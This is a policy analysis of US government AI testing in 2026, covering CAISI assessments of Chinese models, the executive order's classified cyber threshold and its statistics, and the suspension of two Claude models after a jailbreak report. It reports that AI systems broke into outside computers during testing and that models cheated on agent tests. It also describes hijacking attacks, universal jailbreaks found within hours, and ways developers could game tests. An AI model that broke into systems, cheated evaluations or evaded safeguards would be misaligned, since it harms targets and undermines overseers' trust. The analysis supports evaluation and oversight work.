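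| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known browser flaws) | 21 | No score | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard hacking exercises) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
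| SMT 2025 (high school mathematics) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

The two Chinese models nearly match the others on science questions and school mathematics, where the whole field scores near the maximum. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they score little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. Leaked questions could explain part of the contrast, but so could PortBench's harder, longer tasks, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes. The estimate of how many months behind the models are depends heavily on which tests go into the average.

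CAISI's security findings for GLM-5.2 differed from those in its first report on DeepSeek. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 worked. An automated system that tailors attacks to each model needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

The misuse results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required building working attacks, probably because the tasks contained no explicit sign of malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy.

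The danger is at least as great as these results show. CAISI tested only what people can get from GLM-5.2 by prompting it, but the model is open-weight, so anyone who runs it on their own computers can also strip out its refusals. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so someone using Z.ai's online service might see different behavior.

Six days after publishing on GLM-5.2, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute released joint results on Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. The results came out four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests of the model on ExploitBench and on a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

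Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, the most serious outcome is a model running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did it in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access.

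### Security or competition

The hacking scores have the clearest connection to national security, especially when the model's weights are public and its safeguards are weak. A foreign government or a criminal gang can use Kimi K3 without anyone's permission. The biology results matter for the same reason, though in those tests CAISI measured only whether the model would answer.

Hijacking is primarily a problem for customers, but it becomes a national security problem when the customer is a power company or a federal agency. Its importance therefore depends on adoption, since a model that is easy to hijack does little harm if nobody installs it. However, download figures alone don't measure the national security risk, because they only show market share.

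Political narratives fall somewhere in between. They matter if many people get their news from a model or if an agency uses one to summarize foreign events, but much less if a programmer uses one for help with a database.

The finding that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than a DeepSeek model is mainly of commercial interest, though price can affect security indirectly because cheap models spread. Scores in school mathematics aren't much evidence about any particular threat either. Some officials regard America's overall lead in AI as a national security interest in itself. On that view, price and mathematics scores would be relevant to national security, but so would almost any comparison of American and foreign products.

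### Testing American models

Most of CAISI's work with American developers is not public. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

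This was a considerable expansion and a change of emphasis, but the arrangement was nearly two years old and still relied on what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) nonetheless called it a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails.

In September 2025, NIST credited tests by CAISI and the UK institute with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that certain flaws in it were harmless because of other protections. Researchers then showed that by combining the flaws with a known type of attack, they could take over another user's agent about half the time, according to CyberScoop. The case is a good argument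 for outside testing because the product's own engineers had misjudged the flaws.

The British did some of this work separately, testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025. They used prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public. GPT-5 came out that August, so at least part of the testing preceded its release. For most flaws, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed them before or after releasing the product.

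It is also hard to tell how much CAISI contributes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that both OpenAI, in the documents it published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in those it published with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, but its findings may also be classified, or the companies may have agreed to keep them private. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was testing frontier models as before.

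### Comparisons without a pass mark

When CAISI published the first DeepSeek report, Lutnick said that the Commerce Department would ensure American leadership in AI partly "by setting the standards". CAISI found that DeepSeek lagged behind its rivals, cost more and was easier to hijack, but the report set no standard that a model could pass or fail. CAISI didn't state there, or in any later assessment, how easy to hijack a model may be before people should stop using it.

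CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which the security company Gray Swan invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and each model was hijacked at least once. A standard that required a model to resist every attempt would have failed all 13, which illustrates how hard it would be to set a pass mark.

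The ranking was still useful. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models weren't reliably safer, so a buyer couldn't choose on capability alone. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do well to collect attacks that have worked against the most resistant models.

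A comparison is enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but a government deciding whether a product is acceptable needs more, because the comparison changes whenever the rivals do. GLM-5.2 "lags behind the U.S. frontier", yet its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which had been at or near that frontier in February. A stronger model from OpenAI would widen the gap without making GLM-5.2 any safer.

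A legal limit would also make small differences in scores matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment published six days later. That difference is trivial next to Mythos Preview's 57%, but if the legal limit were 23%, it would determine whether GLM-5.2 was allowed.

### Why the public reports are about China

CAISI has published a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models and very little about those of American ones. One could reasonably suspect that the reports are trade policy presented as science. Lutnick encouraged that suspicion by announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, makes a similar connection in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He values the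 reports because they help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and because they support American leadership in AI.

CAISI's defenders can reply that American developers voluntarily share unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and do so in confidence. If CAISI published every flaw it found, it would help attackers, and companies might stop cooperating. CAISI owes Z.ai no such confidentiality because it downloaded GLM-5.2, which was publicly available.

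This is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. The GLM-5.2 report gives hacking scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, measured with some safeguards switched off. CAISI almost certainly needed the companies' help to do that, and it still published the scores. In late 2024, the old AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart went further and published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Confidentiality evidently doesn't prevent reports on American models if the developers and the government want them.

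The findings themselves are harder to dismiss as propaganda, because CAISI reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack. An agency that only wanted to sell American software would have left those results out. Any bias is mainly in CAISI's choice of which models to write about.

CAISI's two assessments from 2025 included results on political content, but none from 2026 did, even though the White House had asked for them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick about the omission and asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda in future. The phrase "as appropriate"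 gives CAISI plenty of discretion, but the omission is hard to explain as an attempt to make Chinese models look worse.

### What happened to publication in 2026

Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the May agreements from its website by 11 May, less than a week after they were made. The department gave no reason. NIST's announcement of the same agreements is now online, so they are public.

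On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government carried out the executive order on frontier AI that Trump had signed a week earlier. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman gave the Journal a general reply that many agencies contribute to the president's agenda.

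Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". CAISI (2026) completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It released the Kimi K3 results on 23 July and updated the Kimi page on 12 August.

Even so, the Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the Center "has stopped publishing its research". The AP also reported that Congress had begun asking about the halt in August, but Budd's letter was earlier. The AP's wording was already too broad if it meant all research, and the Center then released its draft on measuring uplift on 24 November. That autumn, the Center also published its advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

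The AP's claim is better supported if "research" means assessments of named models. In early December, the latest assessment on NIST's list of AI news was the one of Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, but a gap of more than four months is long for an office that had published two assessments in one week.

Officials may have lifted the pause in July and then quietly restored it, or they may have allowed exceptions for Chinese models from the start. The Center may also have had nothing ready after losing its director in July. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. The June instruction can't be the original reason the Center dropped the political tests, because it had already left them out of the DeepSeek V4 report on 1 May.

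The pause does less to explain why CAISI hasn't published separate assessments of American models, since it wasn't publishing them before June either. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. Taylor set up the Center and now runs an AI company. Writing after systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into outside computers during testing, Taylor called for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. The Center's guidance on methods would help a developer run such checks, but a hospital or bank choosing between two American models would still need somebody to publish the results.

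## Setting a threshold for "covered frontier models"

CAISI compared models with one another but never set a pass mark. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed other parts of the government to set a classified threshold, but only for cyber capabilities. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order invites its developer to let the government examine it early.

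### Section 3 of the order

The White House put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (part of Homeland Security) in charge of section 3 of the order, and gave them 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order gives NIST no task of its own.

The three agencies had to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process covers only those capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside it if the model was poor at hacking. Maintaining the process matters because hacking benchmarks become saturated.

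The same process must also set the threshold. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, uses the plural "determinations", which suggests decisions about individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both tasks. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its model's score without learning the score at which a model becomes covered.

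The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Answering requires running the classified tasks on the model, so the government will usually need some access before the designation. The order sets no time limit for this stage.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so two days would satisfy the text. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press accounts tend to shorten this to 30 days before release. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to everyone else on 1 May, the order covers the wait until 31 March and doesn't limit how long the public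 waits after that.

The developer and the government choose the partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. A power company that gets a strong hacking model a month early can find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have the same tool. Section 2 of the order also requires Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also requires a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). A designation therefore marks a model as useful to defenders as well as dangerous, and a model that falls just short of the threshold may become available to hospitals and criminals on the same day.

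Section 3 lets officials examine a model but gives them no power to delay or change it, even if they are alarmed by what they find. Under clause 3(c), nothing "in this section" may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Clause 3(c) only stops officials from citing section 3 as a source of power. It doesn't remove the powers Congress has given them in other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Claude models. A developer who knows about those other powers might not feel free to refuse, even with clause 3(c) in place.

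### The 90-day draft

Axios' *Scoop* (20 May 2026) described a draft that asked developers to show the government a new model at least 90 days before its public launch. Some critical infrastructure operators would also have received access. The draft was a response to officials' alarm at how quickly Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit software flaws.

Trump signed a weaker version, which replaced "at least 90 days" of government access before public release with "up to 30 days" before release to trusted partners. The two numbers are hard to compare because the periods end at different points. If a developer let its partners use a model for 60 days before selling it to the public, the government could still have had the model for 90 days by the public launch, but the signed order doesn't include such a provision.

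It is unclear why the White House cut the review period. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day wait could keep a model off the market until its successor was nearly ready. But thirty days, though plenty for an automated benchmark, is rather short for finding abilities that nobody thought to test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the order, including a review too short to identify risks, narrow criteria, and developers who decline to take part.

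### Compute, capability and uplift

The order leaves the threshold for the NSA to define. Earlier American rules used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, but California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, uses the same 10^26 figure and also counts operations used for later fine-tuning.

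A threshold could also be based on measured capability, such as the share of hacking tasks a model solves, or on uplift, which is the extra success an attacker gets from using the model. The three methods would classify models differently. The table applies them to four imaginary models, with thresholds of 10^26 operations, half of the hacking tasks solved, and a gain in attacker success of 15 percentage points over the best model anyone can already download.

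| Imaginary model | Compute | Capability | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge translation model that is poor at hacking | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A small model trained intensively on hacking | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A cheap copy of a strong model that people can already download | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A small model that solves few tasks alone but coaches novices well | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

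The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. But many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token, training would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, and the model might be nearly as capable.

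As methods improve and chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will miss more of the dangerous models and cover more of the harmless ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given hacking ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations now would take 10^26 in a year and about 3 × 10^25 in two years, so a threshold of 10^26 would soon miss it. If chips also get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations for models with no dangerous abilities.

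Measuring capability avoids these problems because it tests for the danger directly, so it suits the order's purpose better than measuring compute. But a developer learns the result only after paying to train the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the price of running it. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of solving each task in one attempt, and the tester can tell when an attempt has worked. With ten independent attempts, it would solve about 52% of the tasks. If the test fixes a budget in dollars, a tenfold fall in price could move an unchanged model from far below a 50% threshold to just above it. Attackers benefit from the same price cut, so a dollar budget is probably more realistic than a fixed number of attempts, but the NSA would then have to retest old models as prices fell.

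A fixed capability threshold also covers more models every year. A hypothetical threshold of 40% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, would have covered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in July 2026 but not Opus 4.8. Once dozens of cheap models pass 40%, reviewers would have more than they could handle. They could raise the threshold to make their workload manageable, but then models with the abilities that alarmed officials in 2026 would go unreviewed. That might be acceptable if defenders had fixed most of the flaws such models can find.

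Uplift is closest to the harm officials want to prevent. However, an uplift study needs human participants, often hundreds, and would be hard to complete in 30 days. The result also depends on the attacker chosen, since a model might double a novice's chance of success without helping an expert.

An uplift threshold also becomes a poor warning of total danger as freely downloadable models improve. Each new model then adds less to what an attacker could already do, so fewer models cross the threshold even while attackers in general become more dangerous.

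### A model just below the line

Any test with a limited number of tasks will put some models on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Suppose the NSA designates every model that solves at least 50% of its tasks. A model that would solve 48% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks should not be designated, but it could still score 50% or more on the test by chance.

On a test of 100 independent tasks, the model would solve 48 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 5. It would have about a 38% chance of scoring 50 or more. On 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation is about 16 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points, and the chance of a wrong designation falls to about 11%. The table includes other true rates.

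| True rate | Correct decision | Chance of error with 100 tasks | Chance of error with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Leave alone | 3% | Almost none |
| 48% | Leave alone | 38% | 11% |
| 52% | Designate | 31% | 10% |
| 60% | Designate | 2% | Almost none |

Nearly all the errors happen close to the threshold, where they matter least, because a model at 48% is almost as dangerous as one at 50%. But rival developers often release models with similar abilities, and one could be delayed a month by chance while the other is not.

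More tasks help, but good ones are expensive to build. Nobody is likely to build 1,000 exercises that are each as long as the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 assessment. Using 1,000 small variations on 100 flaws would do little better than using 100 tasks.

A larger test also can't correct for testers who get less out of a model than an attacker would. Suppose a model's true success rate is 48% with the testers' methods, but a patient attacker could reach 55%, so the model ought to be covered. The 100-task test would miss it about 62% of the time and the 1,000-task test about 89% of the time, because the larger test's results would fall closer to 48%.

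Retesting could also let a model avoid coverage. If a developer could make trivial changes to a model with a true rate of 52% and request a new test with 100 fresh tasks each time, the model would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring below the threshold at least once in three tests. Pooling the results of all the tests would remove most of that advantage.

### What each error costs

Wrongly designating a model as covered can delay its release to the developer's partners by up to 30 days, plus the time the initial test took. Sales start later, and a rival may launch first. The Congressional Research Service points out that the developer may also face probing questions about the model's design and training data. Government reviewers spend up to a month on a model that didn't need them, and federal systems hold more sensitive details that foreign spies could steal.

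A model that the threshold wrongly excludes goes on sale without early review, and defenders get no head start. If attackers use it to break into a hospital network before the hospital repairs its software, the cost could easily exceed a month of one company's sales. Even if the developer then withdraws the model, attackers may already have found the software flaws they need.

The government can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which it designates a model. Suppose it wants a 95% chance of catching a model with a true rate of 50%. With 100 tasks, it would have to designate every model that scored 42 or more, which would include about 38% of models with a true rate of only 40%. With 1,000 tasks, it could set the cutoff at 474 and would almost never designate a model with a true rate of 40%.

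How low the cutoff should be depends on the consequences of designation. If designation leads only to a month of government access, false alarms do fairly little harm and a low cutoff makes sense. If officials in practice treat covered models as candidates for export controls, a false alarm could take a product off the market, and the same cutoff would be much harder to justify.

### The framework of August 2026

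The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over the final version with a larger group of companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies that are supposed to follow the framework are mostly working from memory.

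Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Officials from several offices take part in the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to fix problems.

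This definition differs from the one in the order, which relies on a measured level of hacking ability. The two are compatible if the framework identifies which models companies should bring forward and the classified benchmark then determines which are covered. In September, however, one of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A new company can't work with a definition that vague, though three laboratories that talk to the White House every week probably can.

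"State of the art" is also a relative standard. A model stops being state of the art when a stronger one appears, even though it is still just as good at hacking. A rival model that reaches the same level six months later might never be covered.

The framework exempts open models and explicitly doesn't restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August. The reason may be partly practical. The framework depends on companies that want to be on good terms with the government, and a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "China doesn't care about that."

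That argument doesn't cover American open models, whose developers do care. An early review is arguably more valuable for these models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. The best argument for the exemption is that open models have usually trailed the closed leaders, so defenders will already have had some time with similar abilities. But in CAISI's July assessment, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an American model only four months older, which isn't much time for a hospital to replace its software.

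The final text also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The omission stood out because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing in July.

### Who has joined, and which models are covered

The White House hasn't named the participants. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. It isn't clear what they agreed to do, or whether any signed anything.

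It is also unknown whether the NSA has designated any model, and the order doesn't require the agency to announce a designation. The best-known limited launch, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came too early to settle the matter. OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July, more than three weeks before the threshold was due. A later OpenAI model, Astra, is an obvious candidate for designation because it was the first to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI sets that level, and the NSA's threshold could be higher or lower.

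It is equally unclear who counts as a trusted partner. No criteria exist at present, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some based on what an organization does. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) records that it also asked the court for a preliminary injunction. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. The suit seeks the text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so developers wouldn't learn what score makes a model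 covered even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House to ask it to publish its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration still hadn't released it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as unreleased on 13 October, and there is no sign that the White House has published it since.

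### The case for and against secrecy

A White House official told Axios that the administration won't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. That amounts to claiming a right to withhold the framework without giving a reason for doing so. There are good reasons for some secrecy, but they apply much better to the test than to the rules around it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the hacking tasks. A developer that knew them could train a model to fail those tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. The tasks could also end up in training data and inflate the scores of models with no unusual ability. If some tasks use unpatched flaws, publishing them would give attackers a list of flaws to exploit. Detailed results could also show attackers which model is best for each kind of attack.

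The threshold is less sensitive than the tasks. A developer that knew the line was 50% might aim for 49%, but it couldn't do this reliably without the tasks. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid a review can also decline to take part instead of gaming the test. But keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for companies to plan. A company that plans to launch in June needs to know by spring whether to leave a month for the government and prepare the secure environment that the review requires.

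Attackers seem unlikely to benefit from knowing who takes part, how a company becomes a trusted partner or how a developer can challenge a decision. A few details about how officials store the models might need protection, and the White House could black those out. Protect Democracy argues that without the text, Congress can't oversee the program and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Independent evaluators who studied the Hugging Face attack also can't tell whether the government tests for that kind of behavior.

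Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. CAISI discovered cheating in its own agent tests only when it searched the records of past evaluations. The NSA's tests could have the same problem, and far fewer people could notice it. Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but published criteria would help an honest administration show that it had not favored a party.

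Stan (2026) emphasizes competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials showed the framework to selected companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. The large firms could therefore suggest changes to the rules and plan around them. The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since the framework seems to exclude open models and many less advanced ones, so most of the companies left out wouldn't face a review anyway. Being left out matters more for a small company about to build its first frontier model, or for a security firm that wants to become a trusted partner and has nowhere to apply.

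Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified but the government publishes a screen based on compute or capability, and updates it as models change. The screen could be deliberately broad, since a false alarm would lead only to the classified test. For example, it might pick out any model that used more than 10^26 operations or solved 30% of a public set of hacking tasks. The capability criterion would catch small models that a compute limit misses. Developers could also run the public tasks themselves months before a launch to find out whether to expect the NSA to contact them.

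## How strong safeguards must be: the June 2026 order on two Claude models

A capability threshold such as the NSA's sorts models by what they can do. Whether the public can safely use a model above the threshold depends on its safeguards, which need a separate standard. A safeguard standard measures how much effort it takes to use an ability that the developer has blocked.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that took two Claude models off the market after a report that researchers had got past the safeguards on one of them. The department had published no standard for how strong those safeguards had to be.

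### Measuring how hard a safeguard is to beat

A standard could measure safeguards by how many hours experts need to find a way past them. Safes already have similar ratings, such as the American TL-30 label, which means that testers with common tools failed to open the door in 30 minutes of work. A standard for models might require that skilled people with ordinary customer access need at least 1,000 hours on average.

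When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that outside researchers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior. If researchers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten equally skilled attackers working full-time would probably find one within a week. To show that the average time to find one is at least 1,000 hours, testers would have to search for about 3,000 hours without finding any.

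The result also depends on which experts do the testing. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS also reports that the institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks. Anthropic described the institute's work as progress toward a universal jailbreak. On either account, the institute got further in days than the bounty hunters did in 1,000 hours. Computing power matters too, since attackers can automate the search. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own GPT-5.6.

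Measuring safeguards in hours doesn't distinguish a trivial bypass from a disastrous one. After the June order, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and CNAS proposed its own scheme for jailbreaks in general.

| Question about the bypass | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
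| On how many kinds of task does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | Not scored separately | Depth |
| How much effort turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Not scored separately |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Anthropic adds up its four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is 0, however broad or well known the bypass is. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because other tools can now find the flaw. Reviewers can raise a level but not lower it.

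Neither scheme's score includes how quickly a bypass is fixed, though Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level if no quick fix exists. Speed matters a great deal for models that run on the developer's servers, because a bypass does less harm if it is fixed in a day than in a month. A standard should also limit false alarms, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

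A complete requirement might therefore be that five specialists with a combined 500 hours must not find a bypass that works on more than a tenth of a secret set of blocked tasks, and that the developer must repair any lesser bypass within three days. The numbers are invented, but a laboratory could test a model against them.

### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to selected defenders of important software through a program called Project Glasswing.

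A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

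Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

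### What each side said about the bypass

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026)). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

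Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account that night. According to the statement, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

By 30 June, Anthropic had examined the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable.

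These tests are the best public evidence about the bypass, although they come from the company with the most at stake. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government offered Sacks's description but published no tests.

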